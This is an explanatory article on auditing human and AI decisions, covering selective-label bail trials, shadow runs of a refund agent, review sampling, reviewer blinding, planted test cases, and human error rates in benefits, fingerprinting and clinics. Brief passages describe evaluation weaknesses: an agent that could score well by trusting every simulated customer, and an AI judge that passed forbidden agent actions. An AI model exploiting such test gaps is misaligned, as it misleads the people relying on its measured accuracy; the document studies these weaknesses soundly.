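Let G be the number of people in each group who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Nobody knows G, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. Without advice, the judge gave signature bonds to 570 of these people, so G − 570 got cash bail unnecessarily. With advice, G − 580 did. Subtracting cancels G and leaves 10 fewer unnecessary cash bails. The advice also prevented 20 visible errors, so it reduced the error rate by 3 percentage points in total.

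The error rates themselves remain very uncertain. G must be at least 580, the number seen to behave in the group with advice, and at most 820, the number who behaved in the group without advice plus everyone in that group who got cash bail. The judge's error rate is therefore between 19% and 43% without advice and between 16% and 40% with it, and the rate with advice is 3 points lower whatever the value of G.

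D’Amour shows that the same result follows from two figures that Lakkaraju and colleagues already used. One is the release rate, which here means the share of people who get signature bonds. The other is the failure rate, the share of all cases that end in a visible error. With the signs written out for this example, the formula is

change in cost = (1 + c) × change in failure rate − c × change in release rate

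where c is the cost of an unnecessary cash bail compared with that of a signature bond that leads to a new crime. If the two cost the same, c is 1. The failure rate fell by 2 points and the release rate by 1, so the change is 2 × (−2) − (−1) = −3 points, as before.

The subtraction works only if the advice affects arrested people's behaviour solely through the judge's decision. It would fail, for example, if they learned that the judge saw a risk score and behaved differently because of it. It would also fail if the advice in one case influenced the judge's decision in another, which is why Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests.

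### Bounds on the tool alone

The trial had no group in which the PSA made the decisions, so the researchers could not compare the tool with the judge in the same way. They could still work out what the tool would have recommended in every case.

The judge decided 943 cases without advice. In 195 of them, the judge gave a signature bond where the tool would have required cash bail, and the records show whether the person committed a new crime. In another 89, the judge required cash bail and the tool would not have, so the outcome on a signature bond is unknown. If 65 of the 195 people committed a new crime, the tool would have been right about those 65 and wrong about the other 130, which is 65 more errors than the judge made. The tool could be right in all 89 of the unknown cases or wrong in all of them. Overall, it could therefore make anywhere from 24 fewer errors than the judge to 154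 more, which means an error rate between 2.5 percentage points lower and 16.3 points higher.

That range is 18.9 points wide, twice the share of cases in which only the judge chose cash bail. Its width does not depend on how many of the 195 people offended, and a larger trial would not shrink it. The range is narrower when the judge is harsher than the tool in fewer cases, and the judge who saw the advice was harsher in only 70 of 948. Because the two groups are alike, Ben-Michael and colleagues can use outcomes from both, which reduces the width to less than 15 points here. They prove that no method can give a narrower range without further assumptions.

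### What the trial found

The advice made no statistically significant difference to the judge's error rate in predicting new crimes, either overall or for either kind of error. This held for the whole sample and for the groups defined by race and sex. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large benefit is unlikely.

The PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge. The difference in missed offenders was generally not significant. For non-white people, the tool's overall error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's.

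Whether the judge or the tool is preferable depends partly on how bad each error is. If an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond that leads to a new crime, the data favour the judge. Below that ratio, the range of possible results is too wide to tell which is better. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100, and the data did not favour the tool at any of them.

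The study also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Llama 3 too would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge, in the whole sample and in every group. The method didn't require letting Llama 3 decide real cases, so it could also test a newer model on the same records. Llama 3 is now an old model, and it received only the PSA's inputs, while the judge saw the person and the rest of the case.

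Ben-Michael and colleagues describe these results as an illustration of their method, because they had data from only about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial. The results also come from one county and one simple tool. They do not contradict the large gains in Kleinberg's simulations, which used a more complex algorithm and different courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed results across the research comparing judges with algorithms, and note that a result may reflect the particular tool more than algorithms in general.

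### Showing that a better rule exists

Regulators often need to know whether an organisation could replace its present rule with a better one. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) warns that an accuracy figure based only on visible outcomes may be too high where accuracy matters most. An organisation could then document its system as the law requires and still misstate how accurate it is.

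Their main result is that a regulator can sometimes prove that a better rule exists without knowing the hidden outcomes. They measure accuracy by the error rate in each of two groups, and fairness by the gap between the groups' approval rates. Their test checks whether any possible set of hidden outcomes would make the present rule impossible to improve. If none would, they can construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the hidden outcomes are.

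Suppose a lender approves applicants with three recent missed payments, and most of them default, in both groups. Refusing the same share of each group for this reason would reduce errors without widening the gap in approvals. The hidden outcomes don't matter here, because the lender has already seen how these loans turned out. But it could not use past loans to prove that it should start approving a type of applicant it had always refused, since all of them might default.

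After a system takes over, its own decisions determine which outcomes the organisation sees, and people may change their behaviour in response to it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which the organisation sees only one type of applicant after deployment, all with the same outcome. Retraining the system on those cases cannot reveal a mistake about anyone else.

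A retailer can observe some of the missing outcomes by paying a small random sample of the claims its agent would refuse and inspecting the goods. This costs the retailer a few refunds, but a court that released a random sample of the people it considered dangerous would take a much greater risk.

### When the agent would have asked something else

The cases so far involve a single decision on a fixed set of facts. Many agents instead gather the facts themselves by asking a customer questions, looking up records and then asking more. A shadow run on past conversations can't show how the customer would have answered the agent, because the record contains only the customer's answers to the clerk.

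Suppose a customer says that a toaster has stopped working. The clerk asks for a photograph of the serial number, sees that it belongs to a different toaster, and refuses the claim. If the agent reads the whole conversation and also refuses, the shadow run counts that as agreement. But the difficult part was asking for the photograph, and the agent might never have done that, in which case it would have paid the claim. The shadow run can also underrate the agent, if the agent would have asked a better question than the clerk did and the record has no answer to it.

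Longer conversations are less likely to provide complete evidence about the agent. If the agent would take the same step as the clerk 90% of the time, independently at each step, it would follow the clerk's path to the end in 59% of five-step conversations and 35% of ten-step ones. In the rest, it would at some point do something that the customer never had a chance to respond to. The retailer has complete evidence only for conversations in which the agent would make all the same choices as the clerk, and it can't use those to tell whether the agent's own way of working is better.

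A partial solution is to stop each recorded conversation at several points and ask the agent what it would do next. Reviewers can then judge whether its questions are sensible. This can expose an agent that forgets to ask for proof of purchase. But every test begins at a point in the conversation that the clerk had reached, so it won't show how the agent copes with the results of its own earlier mistakes.

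The retailer could also have another AI system play the customer. The conversation can then take any direction, but someone has to decide what the simulated customer knows and how honest it is. If 5% of real customers lie about how an item broke and the simulated ones never do, an agent that accepts every customer's account will do very well in the test.

Randomised trials of advice to judges avoid this difficulty because the judge still conducts the hearing. D'Amour points out that the method assumes an outcome depends on the decision and not on who or what made it. This assumption is reasonable when the arrested person doesn't know whether the judge saw a score, but much less so when a customer is talking to the agent, since people may be less patient with a machine or more willing to lie to it. Ben-Michael and colleagues leave settings with several decisions over time to future research.

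Customers may also adapt once they learn how the agent works. If they hear that it pays claims under £20 without asking for a photograph, the retailer will probably receive more false claims for £19. A shadow run on past claims can't reveal this, because the customers who made them had never dealt with the agent. The retailer can only find out by letting the agent talk to some customers, perhaps with a clerk approving each payment at first.

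## How to audit human decisions

To audit past decisions, qualified reviewers decide a sample of the cases again and count how often the original decisions were wrong. Suppose the retailer can afford to review 1,000 of its 10,000 refund claims.

### Fixing the standard in advance

Before anyone reviews a claim, the retailer should write down what makes a decision wrong. If it waits for the results, everyone will know which standard favours the clerks and which favours the agent. The document should include which version of the refund policy applied on each date and whether reviewers may use facts that emerged after the decision, such as the courier later finding the parcel.

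The retailer also needs a rule for claims the reviewers can't settle. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit at Amazon in which a reviewer checked 400 labels on product data, rejected 12 and was unsure about six. The error rate is 3.0% if those six count as right and 4.5% if they count as wrong.

A single verdict on each claim can hide mistakes in how the clerk handled it. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had two people label 120 conversations between an AI agent and a customer. They recorded separately whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it followed the company's policy, and whether it was right to change the customer's records or leave them alone. A refund audit could likewise judge the decision separately from the procedure, because a clerk who pays a valid claim without asking for the required receipt has made the right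 decision but broken policy.

### Choosing which claims to review

The 800 disagreements are enough to rank the clerks and the agent, but not to measure the error rate of either. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) compared two ways of producing answers for 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore. The answers differed in only five reports. Checking those five was enough to show that the two methods were equally accurate, but it took checking all 48 to find that each method was right on only eight.

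In the Amazon audit, a panel of AI judges agreed with 88.9% of 12,726 machine-made labels, and an expert reviewed the rest. Counting only the errors found among the disagreements put the labels' accuracy at 92.6%. An audit of 400 agreements found errors there too, which lowered the estimate to 90.5%.

The retailer therefore has to divide its 1,000 reviews between disagreements and agreements. Petegrosso, Baderdinni and colleagues (2022), in *AB/BA analysis*, use a standard formula that gives each group a share of the reviews in proportion to

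w × √(p × (1 − p))

where w is the group's share of all cases and p is the expected error rate within it. A group deserves more reviews if it is large or if its error rate is close to 50%, where each review is hardest to predict. If the clerks are wrong on about 55% of the disagreements and 3% of the agreements, the formula gives roughly 200 reviews to the disagreements and 800 to the agreements.

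That division is best for measuring the clerks' error rate, whereas comparing the clerks with the agent requires only disagreements. A compromise of 400 disagreements and 600 agreements serves both purposes:

| 1,000 reviews | Margin of error, clerks' error rate | Margin of error, difference from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all claims | ±1.6 points | ±1.8 points |
| 200 disagreements, 800 agreements | ±1.2 points | ±1.1 points |
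| 400 disagreements, 600 agreements | ±1.3 points | ±0.8 points |

Within each group, the retailer must pick the claims at random. A manager who picks the ones that look interesting will overestimate the group's error rate.

### Hiding who made the decision

Reviewers should not know which decision came from a clerk and which from the agent, because labels can affect their judgment. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 556 people which of two passages, one by a human author and one by GPT-4, better matched a literary style. People chose the AI's version 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when the researchers swapped them. Thirteen AI models were even more sensitive to the labels, choosing the AI's version 29.8% of the time with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped ones.

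Judging style is much more subjective than judging refunds, but AI reviewers can show the same bias on technical work. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), some reviewers rated an otherwise identical research paper lower, without checking the data or the code, when it stated that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments.

Medical trials provide mixed evidence on human reviewers. According to *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*, several reviews compared assessors in the same trial who did and didn't know which treatment a patient had received. Those who knew overestimated the benefit by 27 to 36%. The MetaBLIND study, which compared different trials, found no apparent effect of knowing the treatment.

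The type of judgement may explain part of the difference. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found that blinding assessors had a negligible effect when all outcomes were combined, but trials whose assessors knew which treatment each patient received exaggerated the benefit on subjective outcomes. At the refund desk, hiding the source of a decision probably matters little when auditors check whether a parcel arrived, but much more when they judge whether a coat shows signs of use.

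The simplest way to hide the source is to show reviewers the claim and neither decision. Reviewers should also see agreements and disagreements shuffled together, since a reviewer who knows that a claim is disputed may look harder for a problem. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar review. People who could not see the official answers judged every case that at least one of two AI judges had apparently got wrong, plus a sample that both had got right. They could use reference material but not AI assistants, which might have repeated the AI judges' mistakes.

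*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes an audit method to avoid, in which the two AI models under test helped decide the correct label. Two people re-examined disputed labels, and in the final stage they could see the original label and both models' answers. If they still disagreed, the majority of five votes decided, with one vote each for the two people, the original label and the two models. On a yes-or-no question, if the people split and the models agreed, the models' answer always had a majority because one of the people had also chosen it.

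### Deciding each claim afresh

Two reviewers should decide each claim independently, and a third should settle any split without learning how the others voted. Checking someone else's answer is a different task from deciding from scratch. In an example from Bui and Mai, two AI reviewers each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly on their own. When they instead reviewed another model's answers, 786 of which were right, one raised that number to 813 and the other lowered it to 762.

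The retailer may have no better reviewers than experienced clerks. If each reviewer is wrong on 8% of claims, about as often as the clerks being audited, and the reviewers' errors are independent, a majority vote of three will be wrong on only 1.8%. Extra time and access to courier records should reduce the error rate further. But if the reviewers share the clerks' misunderstanding of the rule on opened goods, a majority will repeat it, so the panel should include someone who helped to write the policy.

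Even an error rate of 1.8% can distort the audit. If 3% of the agreements are wrong, this panel will report about 4.7%, because it also wrongly rejects 1.8% of the correct decisions, which make up nearly all of that group. The retailer can correct for this, as described earlier, if it tests the reviewers on claims with known answers. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares testing forensic examiners to checking a measuring instrument, in that failing rules out any claim of accuracy but passing doesn't guarantee accurate work in the field.

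The audit should report how often the first two reviewers disagreed. If they disagreed on 13% of claims, as the two clerks did in the earlier example, they are no more consistent than the people they are judging. The audit should also compare the number of disagreements with the number of errors the reviewers found. At Amazon, a second reviewer who couldn't see the first one's answers agreed with the first on 395 of 400 labels. That is very high agreement, but the five disagreements aren't trivial compared with the 12 labels the first reviewer rejected.

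A consistent reviewer can still be wrong. The AI judge that Im tested gave the same verdict on 98.2% of conversations when it judged them twice, but matched the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2%. In 11 conversations, the agent made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation. The judge passed at least ten of these, while a simple check of whether the agent should have changed anything caught all 11.

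### Working out the error rates

Suppose the reviewers reach these verdicts:

| | All claims | Reviewed | Clerk wrong | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 800 | 400 | 220 (55%) | 180 (45%) |
| Agreements | 9,200 | 600 | 18 (3%) | 18 (3%) |

The clerks were wrong on 238 of the 1,000 reviewed claims, but their error rate is not 23.8%, because disagreements make up 40% of the sample and only 8% of all claims. Each group has to count in proportion to its real size:

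clerks' error rate = 0.08 × 55% + 0.92 × 3% = 4.40% + 2.76% = 7.16%

agent's error rate = 0.08 × 45% + 0.92 × 3% = 3.60% + 2.76% = 6.36%

These are estimates from a sample. The 95% margin of error on each is

1.96 × √(0.08² × 0.55 × 0.45 / 400 + 0.92² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 600) = 1.3 points

so the clerks' error rate is probably between 5.8% and 8.5%, and the agent's between 5.0% and 7.7%. The two ranges overlap, but that doesn't make the comparison a draw. Most of the uncertainty comes from the shared errors, which affect both rates equally and cancel out of the difference. The difference is 0.08 × (55% − 45%) = 0.8 points, with a margin of

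1.96 × 2 × 0.08 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 400) = 0.78 points

The agent's lead on future claims of the same kind could therefore be from almost nothing to about 1.6 points. For these 10,000 claims alone, the range is narrower, about 0.2 to 1.4 points, because the reviewers have already checked half of the disagreements.

If the retailer had not checked the claims on which the clerks and the agent agreed, and had assumed those decisions were all right, it would have put the error rates at 4.4% for the clerks and 3.6% for the agent. The difference would still be 0.8 points, but the agent would seem to remove 18% of the clerks' errors rather than the true 11%. The retailer would also have missed an estimated 276 claims that both got wrong. Fixing whatever misled both of them might help more than replacing the clerks with the agent, which would remove only about 80 errors.

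The audit also helps the retailer interpret its original 92% agreement rate. An agent that never made a mistake would have agreed with the clerks on 92.84% of claims. The real agent's rate is within a percentage point of that, yet it gets about 636 claims wrong.

At ten minutes a claim, two reviewers need about 333 hours between them for the 1,000 claims, and settling disagreements on a tenth of them takes another 17. At £20 an hour, the audit costs about £7,000. If a wrong decision costs the retailer £60 on average, the clerks' 716 errors cost it about £43,000. The audit is easy to justify here, but would be hard to justify for a desk that handles a few hundred small claims a year. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) found disagreement rates between first and second readings of 0.4% to 22%, so the value of a second reading depends heavily on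 the setting.

### When reviewers favour their colleagues

The comparison in this example is close enough that a small bias could reverse it. Suppose the reviewers can tell which decision was the clerk's, and they side with the clerk on 15% of the disagreements where the clerk was wrong. They will then attribute 33 of those 220 errors to the agent.

| | Fair reviewers | Partial reviewers |
|---|---|---|
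| Disagreements where they find the clerk wrong | 220 (55%) | 187 (47%) |
| Disagreements where they find the agent wrong | 180 (45%) | 213 (53%) |
| Clerks' measured error rate | 7.2% | 6.5% |
| Agent's measured error rate | 6.4% | 7.0% |

Excusing 20 of the 220 errors (9%) would produce a tie. Reviewing more claims wouldn't help, because the bias would affect those too. A reviewer who helped choose the agent might be just as biased in the other direction.

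Radiologists often check one another's work. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* notes that these checks find far fewer problems than blinded studies, in which disagreement can reach 30% or more. Some researchers attribute the gap to a reluctance to criticise colleagues, but it may also arise because research studies use more abnormal scans and ask about more kinds of finding. *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations* points out that a reviewer may be a subordinate of the person whose work they review. The retailer can avoid that by choosing reviewers from another team, and can also remove clerks' names from the claims.

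Reviewers can sometimes tell from the record who made a decision, for example when they have to judge a whole conversation and the agent writes in a recognisable style. The retailer can then ask them to guess the source of each decision. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the retailer should treat a close result as unsettled.

### Weighting errors by cost

An error rate treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose the agent is stricter than the clerks, and the errors in the 400 reviewed disagreements divide like this:

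| | False approvals | False denials | Total errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 140 | 80 | 220 | £13,600 |
| Agent | 60 | 120 | 180 | £14,400 |

The last column uses a cost of £40 for a false approval and £100 for a false denial, because a wrongly refused customer may never come back. On these figures, the agent makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes cost more in total. The two would tie on cost if a false denial cost exactly twice as much as a false approval. The retailer should set the costs before the audit and report the ratio at which they tie, so that anyone who disagrees with its costs can see whether the conclusion would change.

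Large claims need separate review. If 50 of the 10,000 claims are for more than £2,000, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about five of them. The retailer can instead review all 50 and count them as a separate group.

### Errors too rare for the sample

Some mistakes, such as refusing a refund on a heater recalled as a fire risk, are so serious that the retailer wants almost none of them. An audit may well find no such mistakes, but that doesn't mean there are none.

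If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no such error in n randomly chosen cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, a sample of n cases would contain at least one error more than 95% of the time, so 3/n serves as an upper limit on the rate.

If the 600 reviewed agreements contain no severe error, the rate among agreements could still be as high as 3/600, or 0.5%, which is 46 of the 9,200 claims. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take 30,000 reviews without a severe error. The same calculation applies to the first phase of Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, which covers 250 patients. Even if reviewers found no dangerous renewals, the rate could be as high as 1.2%.

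Researchers can easily overlook how high the error rate could be when a sample contains no errors. In the Amazon audit, the reviewer rejected none of the 100 labels on which every AI judge had agreed. Scarinci and colleagues treat the error rate for such labels as zero when they calculate the accuracy of the whole dataset. By the rule of three, it could be as high as 3%, which would add nearly 140 wrong labels and lower the accuracy by about one percentage point.

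### Getting more from fewer reviews

Bui and Mai show that an auditor can stop reviewing as soon as the remaining cases could no longer change the choice. If reviewers check the 800 disagreements in random order and find the clerk wrong in 75% of them, the agent's lead will exceed the number of unreviewed claims after about 530 reviews. At 55%, the lead grows more slowly and this takes about 730 reviews, but the retailer can stop after about 640 if it accepts the risk of choosing an option that makes up to 100 more mistakes than the other. Assuming the reviewers are right, this method gives certainty about the 800 claims, while the sample of 400 costs less but leaves some doubt.

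Auditors can also save effort by reviewing the cases most likely to contain errors. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranks hiring decisions by how strongly they appear to be biased. The top 5% of decisions included 55% of the candidates harmed by bias, compared with 6% in a random selection. The paper adds that decisions far down the list need no review. A retailer would have to sample some of its own low-ranked claims before assuming the same, because a clerk and an agent may both confidently make the same mistake on a claim that looks routine.

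*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a method meant for AI systems already in use. An expert reviews every decision whose confidence score falls below a threshold, plus a small random share of the rest. The method then adjusts the threshold based on what the expert finds.

Suppose the retailer wants no more than 10% of the agent's errors to escape review, and it spot-checks 5% of confident decisions. An error found in a spot check probably represents 20 errors, 19 of which escaped review, so the threshold rises sharply and the expert reviews more claims. Each error found below the threshold lowers it slightly, by 1/170 of that rise.

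Over time, the share of errors that escape settles near 10% even if the confidence scores are poor, although poor scores mean more reviews. The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. It says that the escape rate will differ from the target by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / expected number of errors

where η sets how far the threshold moves and γ is the spot-check rate. If η is 0.01 and γ is 0.05, getting within two points of the target takes 6,000 errors, or about 94,000 claims for an agent that is wrong on 6.36% of them. In tests on screening AI responses and labelling text and images, the escape rates were mostly close to the target much sooner than that. Gibbs and colleagues assume that the expert is always right and that every review costs the same, and neither is likely to be true of refunds.

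The same combination can measure the clerks' error rate. Suppose reviewers check the 1,000 most doubtful claims and find 300 clerk errors, then check a random 450 of the other 9,000 and find 21. Each claim in the random sample represents 20 claims, so the estimate is 300 + (21 × 20) = 720 errors, or 7.2% of the 10,000 claims. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that sorting the cases poorly makes such an estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because a person still decides each sampled case.

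### Planted cases

The retailer could slip invented claims into the clerks' queue instead of reviewing real ones. It would know the right answers because it wrote the claims, so it wouldn't need a panel.

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how much care it takes to make test cases look real. Staff at the Houston Forensic Science Center who don't work in the laboratory sections prepare the test cases. They invent a suspect, pick a real street address and package the evidence as the police would. For a drink-driving case, they buy blood with a known alcohol level and remove the supplier's label. The evidence then passes through the police property room, and the request for analysis carries a real officer's name. From 2015 to 2018, the centre submitted 973 such cases and completed 901, and analysts recognised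 only 51 as tests.

The disguise matters because people behave differently when they know they are being tested. Undark (2026) reports that when Houston's firearms examiners spotted a test, they called more of the results inconclusive, which avoids a recorded error. Hundl and colleagues also cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on declared ones. Clerks could similarly avoid recorded errors by referring suspicious-looking claims to a supervisor, so the retailer should record referrals along with approvals and denials.

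Planted cases can also be unrealistic. Many airports test their screeners by adding images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of real luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a study in which 51 screeners rated 600 of these images from one airport. After correcting for how the images were chosen, the study found that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners at the airport caught 88% of the planted threats. If they caught all of the unrealistic ones, they caught only 82% of the rest.

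Adding threats also changes the job. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and the planted images are partly meant to make threats less rare. A refund desk that plants many fraudulent claims may make its clerks more suspicious and so overestimate how vigilant they normally are.

Even realistic planted claims test only the mistakes that their author thought of. If the author shares the clerks' misunderstanding of a rule, the answer key will be wrong too. Planted cases can also end up in real records. The Houston centre reported accidentally uploading two test DNA profiles to CODIS, the database that US police use to match DNA, according to the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025). The retailer would need to ensure that its invented customers never receive real money or appear in its sales figures.

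### Auditing as surveillance

Clerks may object to secret tests, particularly if the results could get them fired. Reviewing past claims is less intrusive, because nobody has to watch people at work. Clerks also can't change their behaviour in response to the review, since they have already made their decisions.

The retailer can tell the clerks in advance what it will measure, remove their names before the review and promise not to use the results for discipline. It gives up little by making that promise, because if 20 clerks share the 1,000 reviewed claims, each has about 50, which is too few to judge anyone fairly. Without names, however, the retailer can't help a clerk who is struggling. Many airports do identify individuals. Under EU rules, they use planted threats to find screeners with low scores, who must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

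Clerks could also benefit from an audit. Without one, the retailer might replace them because of a 92% agreement rate, even if they do the job better than the agent.

### Repeated cases, complaints and control groups

The retailer can check its clerks without an answer key by giving the same claim to one clerk twice or to two different clerks. It should change the customer's name and wait a few weeks so that nobody recognises the claim. Disagreements give a minimum error rate, as in the earlier example of two clerks, but this method can't detect a mistake that everyone makes every time.

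Complaints and appeals cost nothing extra to collect and may reveal a kind of mistake the auditors hadn't considered. But they rarely expose wrongful approvals, and a fall in complaints is ambiguous, because the retailer may have made fewer wrongful refusals or made the complaints form harder to find.

A concurrent control group addresses a different weakness, that past claims may not resemble future ones. The retailer randomly assigns new claims to clerks or the agent during the same weeks, so that both face the same policy and mix of customers. Petegrosso and colleagues used a similar design at Amazon to compare models that detect a smart speaker's wake word. In one comparison on older recordings, the new model caught 3% more wake words than the old one. When they gave the two models to random groups of users at the same time and ran each model on the other's recordings, the improvement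 was 16%. The older recordings were made only when an earlier model detected something, so they left out many of the words that only the new model would catch.

A control group still needs an audit, because someone has to find out which decisions in each group were right. When the difference is small, it also needs far more reviews than a shadow run, in which the clerks and the agent decide the same claims. The retailer would have to review about 15,000 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 7.16% and 6.36%. Reviewing fewer than 800 disagreements from a shadow run gives the same chance. A control group is more useful for finding out what a shadow run can't show, such as whether customers answer the agent less honestly than they answer a clerk.

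## What measured human baselines have shown

Most organisations don't know how often their staff are wrong, but governments and researchers have measured it in a few kinds of work, including benefit payments, fingerprint comparison, primary care and driving. In all four, the human error rate depended on what counted as an error and who had to record it. For robotaxis, these choices can change whether people or the AI system looks safer.

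### Benefit payments

The United States measures the accuracy of its food-assistance programme, SNAP, every year. State caseworkers decide which households qualify and how much they receive. Each month, state reviewers re-examine a sample of cases, about 50,000 a year nationally. According to FOX 5 New York, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) then rechecks about half of them. USDA (2026) put the national payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion.

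That figure is a share of the money paid, not of the cases, so it doesn't mean that caseworkers get one case in ten wrong. Suppose two offices each pay 100 households $200 apiece. One overpays ten households by $200 each, and the other overpays 20 households by $100 each. Both have an error rate of 10%, although the second office made twice as many mistakes. The personal dashboard *Do states accurately determine eligibility and benefits?* criticises news coverage for confusing the two measures. Reviewers also leave out small errors, which in fiscal 2025 meant those of $57 a month or less.

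Overpayments and underpayments both raise the rate. In fiscal 2024, states overpaid by 9.26% and underpaid by 1.67%, according to FOX 5 Atlanta, which adds up to 10.93%. The net cost to taxpayers was the difference, about 7.6%. USDA (2025) noted that the rate does not measure fraud. It includes honest mistakes by households, such as forgetting to report a pay rise, which a caseworker may have had no way to notice. The sample contains only households that received benefits, so the rate leaves out those that a state wrongly refused. A separate measure covers refusals.

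States have also distorted the figures. In 2015, USDA's inspector general found that some states gave cases with errors extra scrutiny to reduce or remove the errors. Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million in 2017 to settle federal claims over their figures, and Texas paid about $15 million in 2018. USDA published no national rate for fiscal 2015 or 2016. The rate was 3.66% in fiscal 2014 and 6.30% in fiscal 2017. Caseworkers may have become less accurate in those three years, but much of the increase probably came from more honest counting.

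States now have a stronger incentive to cheat because a recent law will make those with an error rate of 6% or more pay 5, 10 or 15% of the cost of their benefits, in most cases from as early as October 2027. The second federal review makes cheating harder, but state reviewers still examine every sampled case first.

A single misunderstanding can also account for most of a state's error rate. According to the dashboard, nearly 60% of Alaska's SNAP spending in fiscal 2023 went to overpayments, because the state had misapplied a waiver. An AI agent that learned from Alaska's decisions that year would probably have repeated the mistake and agreed with the caseworkers almost every time.

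A state that wanted an agent to make these decisions would still be far better placed than the refund retailer, because it already has random samples, trained reviewers and a written standard. But it would need to separate caseworkers' mistakes from households' mistakes, and count cases as well as dollars.

### Fingerprints

Fingerprint examiners compare a mark from a crime scene with a print taken from a known person. Casework can't show how often they are wrong, because nobody knows for certain who left the mark. To avoid this problem in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues collected prints whose source they knew. They gave each of 169 examiners about 100 pairs to compare. The examiners could answer that the prints came from the same finger, that they did not, or that the comparison was inconclusive.

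The examiners gave these answers on marks they had judged good enough to identify someone:

| Examiner's answer | Same finger | Different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Same finger | 3,663 | 6 |
| Different fingers | 450 | 3,622 |
| Inconclusive | 1,856 | 455 |
| Total | 5,969 | 4,083 |

Ulery and colleagues found that fingerprint examiners had a false-positive rate of 0.1% (6 of 4,083) and a false-negative rate of 7.5% (450 of 5,969). Five examiners made all the false positives, while 85% of examiners made at least one false negative. A single error rate would have hidden this difference, which matters because a false positive can send an innocent person to prison.

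Both rates count inconclusive answers in the total but not as errors. Excluding them raises the false-negative rate to 10.9%, and counting them as errors raises it to 38.6%. The false-positive rate hardly changes if they are excluded but rises to 11.3% if they are counted as errors.

Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, argue that "inconclusive" is a mistake when the prints contain enough information for a decision. Otherwise, examiners could get a perfect score by refusing every difficult comparison. Arkes and Koehler (2021), in *Inconclusives and error rates in forensic science*, reply that "inconclusive" cannot be an error because it gives no verdict on the source. Both positions are reasonable, so studies should report all three numbers. A retailer should do the same with claims that a clerk or agent refers to a supervisor. If the agent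 refers 20% of claims and the clerks refer 5%, their error rates on the remaining claims are not comparable, because the agent has passed on more of the hard ones.

The 2011 figures may not match everyday casework. The examiners were volunteers who knew they were taking a test, and the researchers chose many difficult pairs. In casework, a second examiner often checks an identification. Ulery and colleagues compared different examiners' answers to the same pairs and found that an independent second opinion would have caught all six false positives and most of the false negatives.

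Later studies broadly confirm the pattern, but their rates vary. When the same team retested 72 of the examiners about seven months later, those examiners repeated roughly nine in ten of their definite answers. A study of palm prints by Eldridge, De Donno and Champod (2021) found a false-positive rate of 0.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.5%. In a 2014 study by the Miami-Dade police, 42 of 995 definite answers on prints from different sources were false positives, or 4.2%. The researchers thought that 35 of those were probably clerical slips, such as recording the wrong finger. Without them, the rate falls to 0.7%. Such a slip may have the same consequences for a suspect as a bad comparison, so anyone measuring a whole laboratory's error rate should count it.

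Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) tested 156 examiners on prints found by searching an FBI database, which tends to return close lookalikes. The false-positive rate was 0.2%, and one examiner made most of those errors. The false-negative rate was 4.2%, well below the 2011 study's rate, but the new total includes marks that examiners had rejected as useless. Excluding those marks, as the 2011 study did, raises the rate to about 5%.

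### Clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) measured how often clinicians made mistakes with and without AI advice. The study, a collaboration between OpenAI and the Nairobi clinic operator Penda Health, covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Some clinicians, chosen at random, had a tool based on GPT-4o that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. They could ignore the warnings. Afterwards, 108 physicians looked for errors in a random sample of 5,666 visits.

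Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. By the study's estimate, the tool prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one treatment error for about every 14. These figures imply that in visits without the tool, the physicians found a diagnostic error roughly a third of the time and a treatment error more than half the time.

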